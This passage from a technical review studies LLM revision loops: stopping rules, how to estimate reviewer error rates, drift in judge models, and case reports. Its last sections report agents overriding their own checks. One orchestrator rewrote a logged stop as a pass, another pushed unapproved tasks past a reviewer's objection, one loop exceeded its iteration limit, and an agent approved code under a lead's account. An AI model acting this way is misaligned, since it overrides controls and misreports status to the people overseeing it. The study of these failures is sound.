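The experiment used EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that measures how efficiently code runs. A program scored zero if it failed its tests, and otherwise scored higher for using less time and memory. The researchers ran three models for ten rounds on 50 tasks, fitted a curve predicting the next score from the current one, and used simulations to find the threshold. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the total cost rose at a steady rate.

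| Model | Average cost of a round | Smallest gain worth buying if a perfect score is worth $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT Codex Mini 5.1 | $0.005 | 0.005 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 | $0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last column follows from the stopping formula. If a perfect score were worth only one cent, a round with Haiku could never make a profit, since even raising the score from 0 to 1 would only cover the round's cost.

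Hammar and colleagues then tested the thresholds on 50 different tasks, with four values of w and three runs for each model. They compared the thresholds with fixed limits of one to six rounds and with an adaptive method that learns, as it runs, which of eleven thresholds works best. The optimised threshold gave the highest average value after costs in all 12 combinations of model and w. The best fixed limit was short when quality was worth little and grew longer as quality was worth more. The adaptive method adjusted to w but never did as well as the optimised threshold.

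This is good evidence for basing the decision on cost, though it comes from one kind of task. The rule also uses only the best score so far. A program that has failed its tests nine times has the same score, zero, as one that has failed once, so the rule predicts the same gain from another attempt, even though nine failures suggest that the author cannot do the task.

### When keeping the best version works

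Keeping the highest-scoring version protects against bad revisions only if they score lower than better versions. In the main stress test by Wu and colleagues, the version with the most votes was correct 69.6 percent of the time, while the fifth revision was correct 11.6 percent of the time. With the nearly uninformative Llama reviewer, the version with the most votes was correct about 34 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent for first drafts. Most of the later versions were wrong, and because the votes had little to do with correctness, each of the five revisions gave a wrong version another chance to be selected.

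Hammar and colleagues' result has the same weakness if the tests are incomplete. A revision that runs faster because it omits a rare case could pass the tests, score higher and replace a correct program. Hammar and colleagues would have counted this as an improvement because they used the same score to choose the program and to evaluate the result.

Some systems keep the original answer unless a revision passes a fixed set of checks. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes one that generates up to three repairs of a mathematical solution and accepts the first that passes. The checks include whether the equations are consistent and whether the solution uses the problem's conditions. This limits damage from repairs that fail the checks, but a plausible wrong repair can still pass.

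A loop can also make its score less trustworthy as it runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises an agent's instructions and has up to three attempts to address each kind of rejection. If all three fail, the loop restores the last version known to work. The model retains the objections to its earlier drafts, which helps it address them but may also teach it what satisfies the grader. In that case, the restored version is safer than the newest approved one only if something other than that grader established that it worked.

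Choosing among versions of one piece of work only requires the reviewer to rank them in the right order, while deciding when to stop requires a given score to mean much the same thing on every task. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested a loop that checks code against a rubric before running it and stops when the score reaches 10. The method remained effective with a model whose scores were poorly calibrated, which the paper attributes to this difference between ranking and stopping. On every model tested, about 90 percent or more of tasks ended by the second round, but reaching a 10 early is useful only when the code is ready.

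### Stopping when the drafts become similar

If no trustworthy score exists, an orchestrator can stop the loop when the author no longer makes substantial changes. Shrivastava tested this on 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages. A program converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between consecutive drafts. The loop stopped after two small changes in a row. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote and reviewed the drafts and also scored each answer from 0 to 1 for qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the passages.

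| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Reviewer's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.670 |
| Two small changes in a row | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| First draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Similarity plus a quality check each round | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Best round, chosen in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

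Stopping on similarity saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but the result was too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02, the largest that Shrivastava was willing to ignore. A plain limit of three rounds saved more tokens at about the same quality. The first draft was at least as good as the output of either rule, so on these questions skipping revision would have saved the most tokens.

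The reviewer never approved an answer early enough to save a round. Adding a quality check after every draft reduced the number of rounds but more than doubled token use, because judging the drafts used more tokens than skipping rounds saved.

Choosing the best round in hindsight scored 0.115 above running all six rounds, but this difference probably overstates how much a better stopping rule could gain. The quality scores are noisy, so picking the highest of six would show a gain even if all six drafts were equally good. Measuring the true gain would require a second, independent score for the chosen drafts.

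One of Shrivastava's examples also shows that adding a lot of text to a draft can barely change its embedding. The question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the drafts grew from 16 words to 162. The fourth draft was 52 words longer than the third, but the distance between their embeddings was only 0.007, well below the stopping limit of 0.06. A measure this insensitive to added text could also miss a small change that reverses the answer.

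Counting edited characters catches smaller changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. They called an abstract settled when two revisions in a row each edited less than 2 percent of its characters and changed its length by less than 3 percent. All 50 settled, after an average of 1.4 revisions with the model's randomness turned off and 2.4 at its normal setting. They propose ending the loop once the text settles.

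But the instructions required the model to preserve every claim and number. If an original abstract had reported a false result, a model following them would have polished the sentence and kept the error. A Gemini model chose the tenth version over both the original and the first revision in all ten sequences it judged, which is evidence of better style. Wu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of change do not capture scientific correctness.

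An answer can stop changing because it is right or because its author cannot see what is wrong with it, and it may change again later. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly interrupted models while they were working on a problem and asked for their current answer. A simple rule stopped a run once the model had given the same answer three times in a row with high confidence. The rule stopped 1,477 of 1,500 runs, and 50.5 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 90.7 percent when the same problems ran to completion.

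Agreement at the end of a run was much better evidence, since 90.4 percent of the runs whose last five answers agreed were correct. An orchestrator can't use that figure to set its rule, because it has to act the first time the answers agree, without knowing whether they will change later. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found the same kind of failure, in which models repeated a wrong answer for several steps before correcting it. Both studies examined unfinished reasoning by a single model, so the loss may be smaller when an author submits complete drafts to a reviewer.

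Some loops must meet a second condition before they stop. *TASR* (2026) adds one retrieved passage at a time and stops only when the answer repeats and the model's preference for it over the alternatives is strong enough. This should rule out some chance agreements, but an author that confidently repeats a mistake would pass both tests.

### Loops that stop too early

Reviewers can end a loop before any revision happens. In a test of the Self-Refine method, *ATLAS* (2026) found that the model giving feedback often accepted the first draft, so most questions ended after a single review. Stopping that early saves money when the draft is good, but it leaves the author no chance to fix a wrong one.

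*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of stopping early in a system of 15 agents that answer a question and then revise after reading one another's answers. It compared letting a model decide when the answers agree well enough, stopping when the majority answer stays the same for two rounds, and stopping after a fixed five rounds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average score over three sets of difficult questions was 72.3 percent under each of the first two rules and 71.9 percent under the fixed limit. Letting the model decide preserved accuracy at 49 percent of the cost.

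That result depended on a minimum of two rounds. In the stopping prompt, the researchers told the model to continue if it found any difference between the answers and discouraged it from finishing before the third round. When they let it stop after one round, it still often stopped too soon, and accuracy fell. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the agents' average accuracy was 21.1 percent in the first round, 28.7 in the second and 32.4 in the sixth, so most of the gain came in the second round.

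The share of questions for which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 51.9 percent in the first round to 33.9 percent in the sixth. As the agents moved towards agreement, they discarded some correct answers that only a few of them had found. An orchestrator that waits for agreement can therefore lose the right answer to some questions even while the average score is rising.

Agents can also stop before finding improvements they are able to find. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025), a model suggested ways to make programs run faster. A compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, checked that each change preserved the program's results, and the system measured the new speed. The model could end the session by declaring that no promising changes remained, and it often did so too early, after either one large improvement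 or several failures.

An experiment tested what happened when the system kept Gemini 2.0 Flash working after it tried to stop. Across 150 test programs with 40 runs each, the typical speed matched that of a full 30-round session only after the system had overridden the model's first five attempts to stop. A full session made the programs about 2.7 times as fast as the originals, compared with 2.15 times after ten rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now old, and newer models may be better at judging the remaining opportunities to speed up a program.

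Pushing the model to keep working was safe because the compiler rejected changes that would alter the results, and the system kept the fastest version. The same pressure would have done harm to an author's work in McAndrews's experiments, where forced revision broke working programs. An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence in both cases, but overruling it makes sense only when the loop can recognise and discard a worse version.

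Requiring a minimum number of rounds guards against stopping too early, but no single minimum suits every task. In *SEPAL* (2026), a team of models revised its answers for four rounds, and the first round supplied 89 percent of the average gain. On yes-or-no reading questions, the gain over the first answers grew from 5.7 points after one round to 6.9 after four. On a varied set of reasoning problems, it shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 points because later revisions spoiled more answers than they fixed.

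A short experiment may also fail to show that a loop stops too early. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that a writer and an editor with at least 7 billion parameters have a 90 percent chance of reaching their highest score within five rounds. The researchers ran at most five rounds, so they could not see whether a sixth would have raised the score. An operator can check whether its own limit is too low by letting a sample of finished loops run for a few extra rounds and grading the versions before and after.

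## Estimating a reviewer's error rates from limited data

Published rates often don't carry over to a new task, so an operator has to measure the rates on their own loop. These are the base rate, the error rates p_a and p_r and, if a rejection leads to a revision, the repair rate α and the damage rate β.

### Counting errors on labelled cases

The direct method is to sample the author's real drafts, have an expert or a trusted test suite label each one correct or defective, run the reviewer on all of them and count its errors. If the sample were the 100 submissions in the running example, p_a would be 9 out of 30 and p_r would be 14 out of 70. The 95 percent interval is 17 to 48 percent for p_a and 12 to 31 percent for p_r. The estimate of p_a is less certain because only 30 of the drafts were defective.

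Errors in these rates carry over into anything the operator calculates from them. The approval rate on new work equals p_a + b·J, where b is the base rate, so the operator can estimate b without new labels by calculating (approval rate − p_a)/J. An approval rate of 0.65 gives a base rate of 0.70 if p_a is 0.3 and J is 0.5, but 0.625 if p_a and J are both 0.4. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for this kind of estimate that include the uncertainty in the reviewer's measured error rates.

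The labelled drafts should come from the author whose work the reviewer will judge. Using a separate sample for each of two authors doubles the labelling, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends checking how well the reviewer tells good drafts from bad ones for each author before relying on one shared sample.

An operator who wants a low false acceptance rate needs many defective drafts to prove it. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, studied a platform that changes its own agents and releases the changes once an automatic reviewer approves them. They calculate that showing a false acceptance rate of at most 5 percent takes about 59 separate defective tasks, with no false acceptance among them. If the true rate were 5 percent, the reviewer would catch each defect with probability 0.95, and would catch all 59 with probability

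0.95^59 = 0.048

If a reviewer's true false acceptance rate were 5 percent or higher, it would make no false acceptances in 59 tasks less than 5 percent of the time. A reviewer with no false acceptances in 59 tasks therefore has a rate below 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 58 tasks, the probability at a 5 percent rate is 5.1 percent, slightly above the cutoff. If the reviewer makes one false acceptance, the same conclusion requires 93 tasks. Showing that the rate is at most 1 percent requires 299 tasks with no false acceptances.

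An author that is right 70 percent of the time produces 59 defective drafts in about 200 submissions. One that is right 95 percent of the time needs about 1,180, so the labelling takes more work as the author improves. Planting defects in correct drafts takes less work, but the reviewer may notice planted defects more easily than the author's own.

The 59 tasks must be separate because a reviewer tends to repeat its mistakes. Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge on 20 airline customer-service tasks, with four runs of each. The judge approved 4 of the 42 failed runs, all from the same task. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper limit of about 20 percent on the false acceptance rate, but counting tasks instead of runs gives about 37 percent. Testing 59 runs of one task might only show that the reviewer can recognise one particular defect. Successive drafts within a loop have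 the same problem because one fault can persist through several revisions.

### When an error in the estimate changes the decision

Suppose the operator has measured p_a as 0.3 but the true rate is 0.4. The share of defective work among approvals is then

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.68 = 17.6 percent

instead of 13.8 percent. The table shows how this affects the range of cost ratios in which the orchestrator should follow a single verdict. The top and bottom rows are the ends of the interval from 100 labelled drafts, with the base rate and p_r unchanged.

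| True p_a | Defects among approved work | Follow the verdict when C_FA/C_FR is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 8.3% | 0.56 and 11 |
| 0.30 | 13.8% | 0.67 and 6.2 |
| 0.40 | 17.6% | 0.78 and 4.7 |
| 0.48 | 20.5% | 0.90 and 3.9 |

If p_a is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the right action changes in only two ranges of the cost ratio. Between 4.7 and 6.2, the orchestrator should no longer accept approved work, and between 0.67 and 0.78, it should now accept even rejected work. An operator who puts the ratio at 2 or 3 doesn't need a better estimate of p_a, because following the verdict is right across the whole interval.

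A wrong decision also does little harm when p_a is close to the limit. At 5 to 1 with p_a at 0.4, following the verdict loses 74 units per 100 submissions, compared with 70 for rejecting everything. With p_a at 0.48, following the verdict would lose 86.

### Estimating the error rates without labels

Wu and colleagues estimate p_a and p_r from repeated votes, without knowing which drafts are correct. In the running example, if a reviewer votes 16 times on each draft, correct drafts should get about 13 approvals and defective ones about 5. Wu and colleagues assume that the vote counts come from two such groups. They guess the size and approval rate of each group, calculate the probability that each draft belongs to each group, and use those probabilities to improve the guesses. They repeat this until the estimates stop changing noticeably, try several starting points and keep the best fit.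 They assume that the group with the higher approval rate contains the correct drafts.

This fit estimates only the reviewer's error rates. Wu and colleagues estimated the base rate from labelled first drafts, and α and β from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts, before and after revision. The method can't be used with a deterministic check, such as a fixed test suite, because it gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same draft.

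On 300 drafts by the main model, the fit estimated the approval rate for correct work at 0.91, close to the true 0.88, but estimated p_a at 0.23 when the true value was 0.49. A likely reason is that defective drafts that repeatedly fool the reviewer get nearly as many votes as correct ones, so the fit groups them with the correct drafts. It underestimated p_a by 0.16 to 0.31 in all eight configurations that used Qwen models.

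These errors often did not change the decisions. For Mistral, the estimate of p_a was 0.66 too low, yet final accuracy was 46.3 percent, compared with 46.7 percent when the same rule used the true rates. Revision was so harmful for Mistral that even a badly wrong estimate usually led to the right action.

Bad estimates caused the drop to 22.3 percent with Llama 3 8B described earlier, since the same rule scored 80.3 percent with the true rates. The reviewer approved 39 percent of correct drafts and 36 percent of defective ones (J = 0.03), so the vote counts did not form two groups that matched correctness. More data made the estimate of p_r worse. The fit gave 0.27 from 120 drafts and 0.077 from 300, while the true value was 0.609.

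Suppose a draft gets three approvals out of eight. With the true rates, that count is equally likely for correct and defective work, so the belief that the draft is correct should stay at 0.80. With p_r at 0.077, correct work would almost never get so few approvals, and the belief falls to about 0.002. The orchestrator then asks for a revision, which spoiled 94 percent of correct answers in this setting. For typical vote counts, Wu and colleagues' formula gives beliefs that are too low, which would also explain why the loop kept revising, though they attribute the failure to beliefs that were too high.

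Even an inaccurate estimate could avoid this. The rule recovered once its value for p_r reached about 0.30 to 0.35, roughly half the true rate. Before trusting a fit, the operator should use a separate labelled sample to compare how often the reviewer approves correct drafts and defective ones. If the two rates are close, Wu and colleagues recommend the vote-margin fallback instead.

### Knowing the sign of the gain

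The orchestrator doesn't need the exact gain from a revision, only whether it exceeds the smallest worthwhile gain, τ. Let Ĝ be the estimated gain and B a margin of error that is large enough with, say, 95 percent probability. Wu and colleagues show that the action is right with at least that probability if

Ĝ − B > τ, in which case the orchestrator should revise, or

Ĝ + B ≤ τ, in which case it should accept.

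If neither condition holds, the data are not enough to decide. B is the largest error in the gain found by varying each rate across its confidence interval.

In the running example, a defect costs 50 times as much as a revision cycle, so τ is 0.02. The estimated gain from revising is 0.20 after a rejection and −0.03 after an approval, so the best guess is to revise only after a rejection. Suppose these estimates come from 100 labelled drafts, each with a labelled revision. If all four rates are at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, the gain could be as low as −0.01 after a rejection and as high as 0.09 after an approval. Both limits are on the wrong side of τ, so neither decision meets the condition. With 1,000 labelled pairs and the same observed rates, the lower limit after a rejection is 0.13 and the upper limit after an approval is 0.01, so both decisions meet it.

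This test is strict, because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the worst direction at once. An operator with 100 pairs should still act on the best guess if the alternative is an arbitrary rule, but treat it as provisional. Wu and colleagues used the condition to analyse their results, and the rule in their experiments depended only on the estimated sign.

The amount of data required grows quickly as the reviewer gets worse or the true gain gets closer to τ. In a simplified version of the loop, the required sample size is proportional to 1/(J²Δ²), where Δ is the distance between the true gain and τ, so halving either J or Δ quadruples it. In simulations, the estimated sign was wrong 18.3 percent of the time when J was at most 0.15 and Δ at most 0.10, and 1.4 percent of the time when J was above 0.4 or Δ above 0.30.

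### The missing outcomes of rejected work

A running loop provides labels only for the work it accepts. Users eventually report defects in shipped work, but the author revises rejected work at once, so nobody learns whether the original was correct. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a customer repays only if it makes the loan.

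The defects found in approved work aren't enough to tell an excellent reviewer from one that does worse than chance. Suppose users find every defect in the 65 approved pieces of the running example. The operator then knows that 56 were correct and 9 defective, but nothing about the 35 rejected pieces. If all 35 were defective, p_r is zero, p_a is 20 percent and J is 0.80. If all 35 were correct, p_r is 38 percent, p_a is 100 percent and J is −0.38.

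A correct revision doesn't show whether the original was defective, because the author may have repaired a defect or left correct work alone.

The remedy is to save every rejected original and have a trusted expert audit a random share of them. The audit can happen later, so it doesn't delay the loop. Suppose the reviewer approves 650 of 1,000 submissions and rejects the other 350, and the operator audits 10 percent of the approved pieces and 20 percent of the rejected originals. Each approved piece in the audit then represents 10 approved pieces, and each rejected original represents 5 rejected ones.

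| | Audited | Found correct | Found defective | Estimated correct | Estimated defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 65 | 56 | 9 | 560 | 90 |
| Rejected | 70 | 28 | 42 | 140 | 210 |

The weighted counts give p_a = 90/300 = 0.3 and p_r = 140/700 = 0.2, the true values. Without the weights, the same audits would give p_a = 9/51 ≈ 0.18 and p_r = 28/84 ≈ 0.33. The weighting works only if the pieces are chosen at random, because auditing only the suspicious ones would bring back a bias that no weighting could remove.

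Even after these 135 audits, p_a is uncertain because it depends heavily on the nine defects found among approvals. The uncertainty in that count alone is consistent with values of p_a from about 19 to 43 percent. If the expert also grades the revised versions of the rejected originals, the same audits provide estimates of α and β for the drafts the loop revises.

### When the error rates change

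A measured error rate applies to a reviewer with a particular model, prompt and kind of work. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 recommended accepting was 52 percentage points lower than the share for Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. Between two versions of Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Changing the prompt moved a given model's share by at most 25 points, and the two Opus versions were still 79 points apart when both were told that about 30 percent of papers are accepted.

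The conference had not yet made its decisions, so Guo's figures don't show which version was more accurate. But the two Opus versions ranked a separate set of 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Much of the change therefore seems to be in how strict the reviewer is, which a new cut-off can correct.

Other changes are harder to correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared adjacent versions of three open models on research proposals. One Qwen update was more lenient than its predecessor, so newer models aren't always stricter. After a Mistral update, 93 percent of proposals got the same score, and no cut-off can separate pieces with identical scores. Zhang and Yang propose auditing each new version before adopting it, using about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. If only the scale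 has moved, the operator can adjust the cut-off. If the examples now rank differently, the operator needs to replace old scores. If most scores are now the same, the operator should not use the new version. The examples should come from the operator's own type of work, because the same Mistral update could still distinguish good from bad in code review.

Wang and Qi found a similar failure in their platform's own reviewer, which was supposed to penalise training data dominated by a few tasks. It returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, no matter how unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. They recommend deleting the information the reviewer is supposed to judge and checking that its score changes. If a reviewer's model or settings change, they also treat it as unmeasured until it has rescored a fixed labelled set.

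*Who Drifted* (2026) points out that when a fixed set of examples keeps the same human labels, a change in the scores must come from the reviewer and not from the author. But error rates can also change when the reviewer stays the same and the incoming work changes, which *PromptOps* (2026) includes in its definition of drift. A fixed set can't detect that, so the operator also needs to keep auditing random samples of new work.

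The loop itself can change a reviewer's error rates. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three models to check correct mathematical solutions, sometimes after showing them an earlier exchange in which they had reviewed and repaired a different solution. That exchange lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, for every model and wording tested. They detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, although their test for this was less sensitive. An operator whose reviewer remembers earlier rounds should measure its error rates with that history in place.

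### Adjusting the cut-offs while the loop runs

Some recent methods update the cut-offs continuously instead of relying on a single measurement. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a reviewer two cut-offs, like the two thresholds described earlier for consulting an expert, and sends work that scores between them to a trusted checker. It also sends the checker a small random share of the clear cases. Without those checks, a loop whose upper cut-off had drifted too low could accept nearly everything without anyone noticing the mistake.

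To hold the false acceptance rate at a target x, the method moves the upper cut-off whenever a check finds a defective piece:

- if the piece scored above the cut-off, it raises the cut-off by η(1 − x)/q
- if the piece scored below the cut-off, it lowers the cut-off by ηx/q

Here η sets the step size and q is the probability that the method checks that piece. Dividing by q gives rarely checked pieces more weight, as in the audits above. The upward and downward moves balance when a share x of defective work scores above the cut-off. A similar rule for the lower cut-off controls false rejections.

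*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends this to several reviewers. Each reviewer has its own pair of cut-offs, and the method picks one at random for each piece of work, gradually favouring those whose scores cost little to obtain and are close to the true labels. The experiments used two small Qwen models on mathematics, logic puzzles, factual questions and algebra, with a target of 20 percent for both error rates. The method met both targets on all four tasks, while each reviewer on its own exceeded the false acceptance target every time. On competition mathematics, the single reviewers had false acceptance rates of 77 and 58 percent, compared with 16 percent for the method.

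Some of that improvement may come from the new method's use of how many of the author's five answers to a question agreed, rather than from choosing between reviewers. The reviewers' own scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on the mathematics problems.

The method still needs true labels, and it used them for 15 to 25 percent of the pieces. Its guarantee, like the one for a single reviewer, holds for any stream of work but allows the error rate to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as labels accumulate. In Kiyani and colleagues' version, one part of that allowance is √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)), where N is the number of defective pieces, q is now the lowest checking probability and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 600 defective pieces, a 10 percent checking rate and δ at 5 percent, this part alone is 38 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about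 35,000 defective pieces. The cut-offs may work well with far fewer, but this is not guaranteed.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) obtains a tighter bound by controlling the error rate on average over the method's random choices, rather than with high probability in a single run. With a 10 percent spot-check rate and η at 0.1, the average false acceptance rate is within 5 points of its target after 400 defective pieces. The guarantee is weak when defects are rare. The method has no false rejections because everything it doesn't accept goes to an expert, but the expert's time may be expensive.

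These methods keep error rates near set targets, but the operator has to choose those targets based on how bad each kind of error is. They also assume that the trusted checker is always right. In Hajihashemi and Shen's tests on competition mathematics and factual questions, the checker was GPT-4o, so the measured error rates measure how often the method disagreed with another language model.

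## Observation of review loops in use

The working systems described here stopped after a fixed number of rounds, after a clean review or on a developer's judgement. None based its stopping rule on measured error rates. The systems' code and records show that approval sometimes happens without any review of the work.

### Source code: approval by default

*Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer* contains an explicit acceptance rule for Honegumi RAG Assistant, which writes Python scripts for Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which experiment to run next. The reviewer may send a script back twice. After that, the program approves the script "regardless of quality" to prevent an endless loop. It checks the number of revisions before it calls the reviewer, so no model reviews the third draft.

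This cap lowers the acceptance threshold to zero in the last round. In the running example with the better author, 14 of 100 submissions fail two reviews. Their third drafts are correct with probability 0.55, so releasing them without review lets through 6.3 defects on average. These drafts make up 14 percent of the output but contain almost a third of its defects.

The table compares the options for each of these drafts. As before, a shipped defect costs 50 and a handover to a person costs 15.

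| Action on the third draft | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release it unread | 22.5 |
| Hand the task to a person | 15 |
| Review it, release it if approved, otherwise hand the task over | 13.1, plus the cost of the review |

The same calculation works for reporting failure if the user's loss from getting no script replaces the 15. If the loss from the extra review is small, releasing the draft unread is the best choice only when the loss from giving up is more than about 37, or three quarters of the loss from a defect.

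Returning the best version wouldn't help in this example. A yes-or-no reviewer gives both rejected drafts the same mark. After rejection, the first draft had a 0.40 probability of being correct and the second has a 0.30 probability, so both are less likely to be correct than the new draft, at 0.55. Keeping the best version is more useful when the reviewer gives scores and revision often does harm.

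The program also approves a script if the call to the reviewer fails. If it has no key for the model service, it only searches the script for placeholders such as "TODO" and approves anything without them. When it approves a script at the limit or after an error, it adds a note, which a developer could use to warn the user. The code doesn't show how often this rule releases a defective script.

### Pilot: failed reviews that counted as complete

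*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a pilot with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in which one reviewed the other's finished answers. In eight of the 20 pairs of answers and reviews, the reviewer found something material, meaning that acting on it would substantially improve the answer. With so few pairs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent.

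Claude's reviews of Codex had a material finding in 2 of 10 cases, and Codex's reviews of Claude did in 6 of 10. The tasks differed between the two groups, so this doesn't show which is the better reviewer. A single Claude model judged once per case whether the findings were material. The reviews came after the user had the answer, so the pilot didn't measure whether the work improved.

Xu and Chen discovered three faults in their own software. It recorded a review as complete when:

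- the reviewer had received only part of the work, in one test just 1 percent of it, and replied with a clean verdict
- someone had cancelled the review while its process was shutting down
- the reviewer's process had ended with an error after printing a well-formed verdict

The pilot's reviews were advisory, but a loop that treats "complete, with no objection" as approval would accept the work in all three cases. These false acceptances would be caused by the orchestrator, not by the reviewer's judgement.

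If a share f of reviews fail and count as approvals, the loop's false acceptance rate is f + (1 − f)p_a, and its J is (1 − f) times the reviewer's own J. In the running example, a failure rate of 10 percent raises the false acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.37 and lowers J from 0.50 to 0.45. Testing the reviewer model separately would not reveal the change.

Xu and Chen had already begun a follow-up study when the error-exit fault was discovered. Their software had not saved the exit status of each review, so they couldn't tell which of the 25 completed observations the fault had affected. They set all 25 aside and started again. An orchestrator should therefore save each review's verdict along with evidence that the reviewer received the whole work and that the review finished normally.

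### Case report: an orchestrator that overruled its checks

An orchestrator can also carry on after a check has worked. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the records of nine of their own projects and sub-projects, including software, books and a research paper. Claude Code did the work, and almost all the controls were instructions that the same model had to follow.

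After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project's files with an earlier inventory. Its instructions were to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks, but work stopped in only four of those cases. In one case, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the orchestrator continued. Most of the flagged changes came from file-synchronisation software or from the authors' own requests, so continuing was often harmless.

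Overruling the reviewer did more harm in another case. The orchestrator misread a message from the authors as permission to replace some figures in a book. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator had edited the tasks and sent them out without another review. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement. The reviewer's false acceptance rate would not include this failure, because the reviewer had correctly objected.

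Abdo and Brom also cite a study of scientific software in which loops exceeded limits stated only in the prompt. One ran for 67 iterations against a limit of 30. In another study they cite, at a financial technology company, the only approvals for 71 of 263 code changes came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Limits and human approvals are more dependable when the surrounding program enforces them and the agent cannot change them.

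### Case reports: how many rounds, and what ended them

Two case reports give the number of defects found in each round of review. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude agents check 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of seven other agents. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) had an agent make a large change to a program and then check it against a written specification in fresh sessions.

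| Case | Defects reported in each round |
|---|---|
| Calboreanu, instructions for agents | 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1, 0 |
| Abenhaïm, program code | 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0 |

A round with few findings was a poor sign that the work was ready. Stopping after the first round with two or fewer defects would have ended Calboreanu's loop after round 4 and Abenhaïm's after round 5, but later rounds found another 14 defects in the first and 62 in the second. The corrections may have introduced some of these, and neither report includes an independent check that every finding was a real defect.

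In Calboreanu's study, the reviewer found the most consequential defect in round 8. One agent's instructions called a field "priority_score", while the next agent's instructions called it "fix_priority". The mismatch could have broken the handover without any error message. In the early rounds, the reviewer saw only one file at a time and so could not have found it. Part of the long tail therefore came from a change in what the reviewer saw, and a reviewer with all the files from the start might have needed fewer rounds.

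Calboreanu stopped after one clean review but recommends requiring two in a row. In a separate test on a small artificial specification, Claude missed a planted mismatch between files in one of three runs. At that rate, two reviews would both miss the defect one time in nine, if the misses were independent.

Abenhaïm required two clean reviews of the code. Before that, 14 rounds of review on the specification had produced about 85 corrections, and the last round was clean. The whole process took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions with the program. Even if every session were an independent test and every bug were obvious, 30 clean sessions would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and nobody independent repeated the work.

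Abdo and Brom's reviewer found no defect in only five of 111 reports, although its instructions described "no defect found" as the usual answer. Across three projects, the orchestrator requested 30 more reviews after a report with no blocking problems, 29 of them in a single project. Six of the 30 found a blocking problem. The document had changed between reviews, so the earlier review may have missed the problem or a revision may have introduced it. The 30 reviews used about half of the reviewer's tokens in those three projects.

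Smaller tasks needed fewer rounds. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reviewed each task until a round found no defect. The first 11 tasks took one to four rounds, 2.5 on average. One defect was a test suite that accepted programs that broke one of the task's stated rules.

*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes a website that Claude Code wrote and Codex reviewed in a fresh session. After Claude Code had dealt with the findings, another review found more problems in both the data processing and the site. Browser checks also exposed dates that were correct when the program built the site but became wrong as time passed. Because the code looked plausible, running the site was a better test than reading the code.

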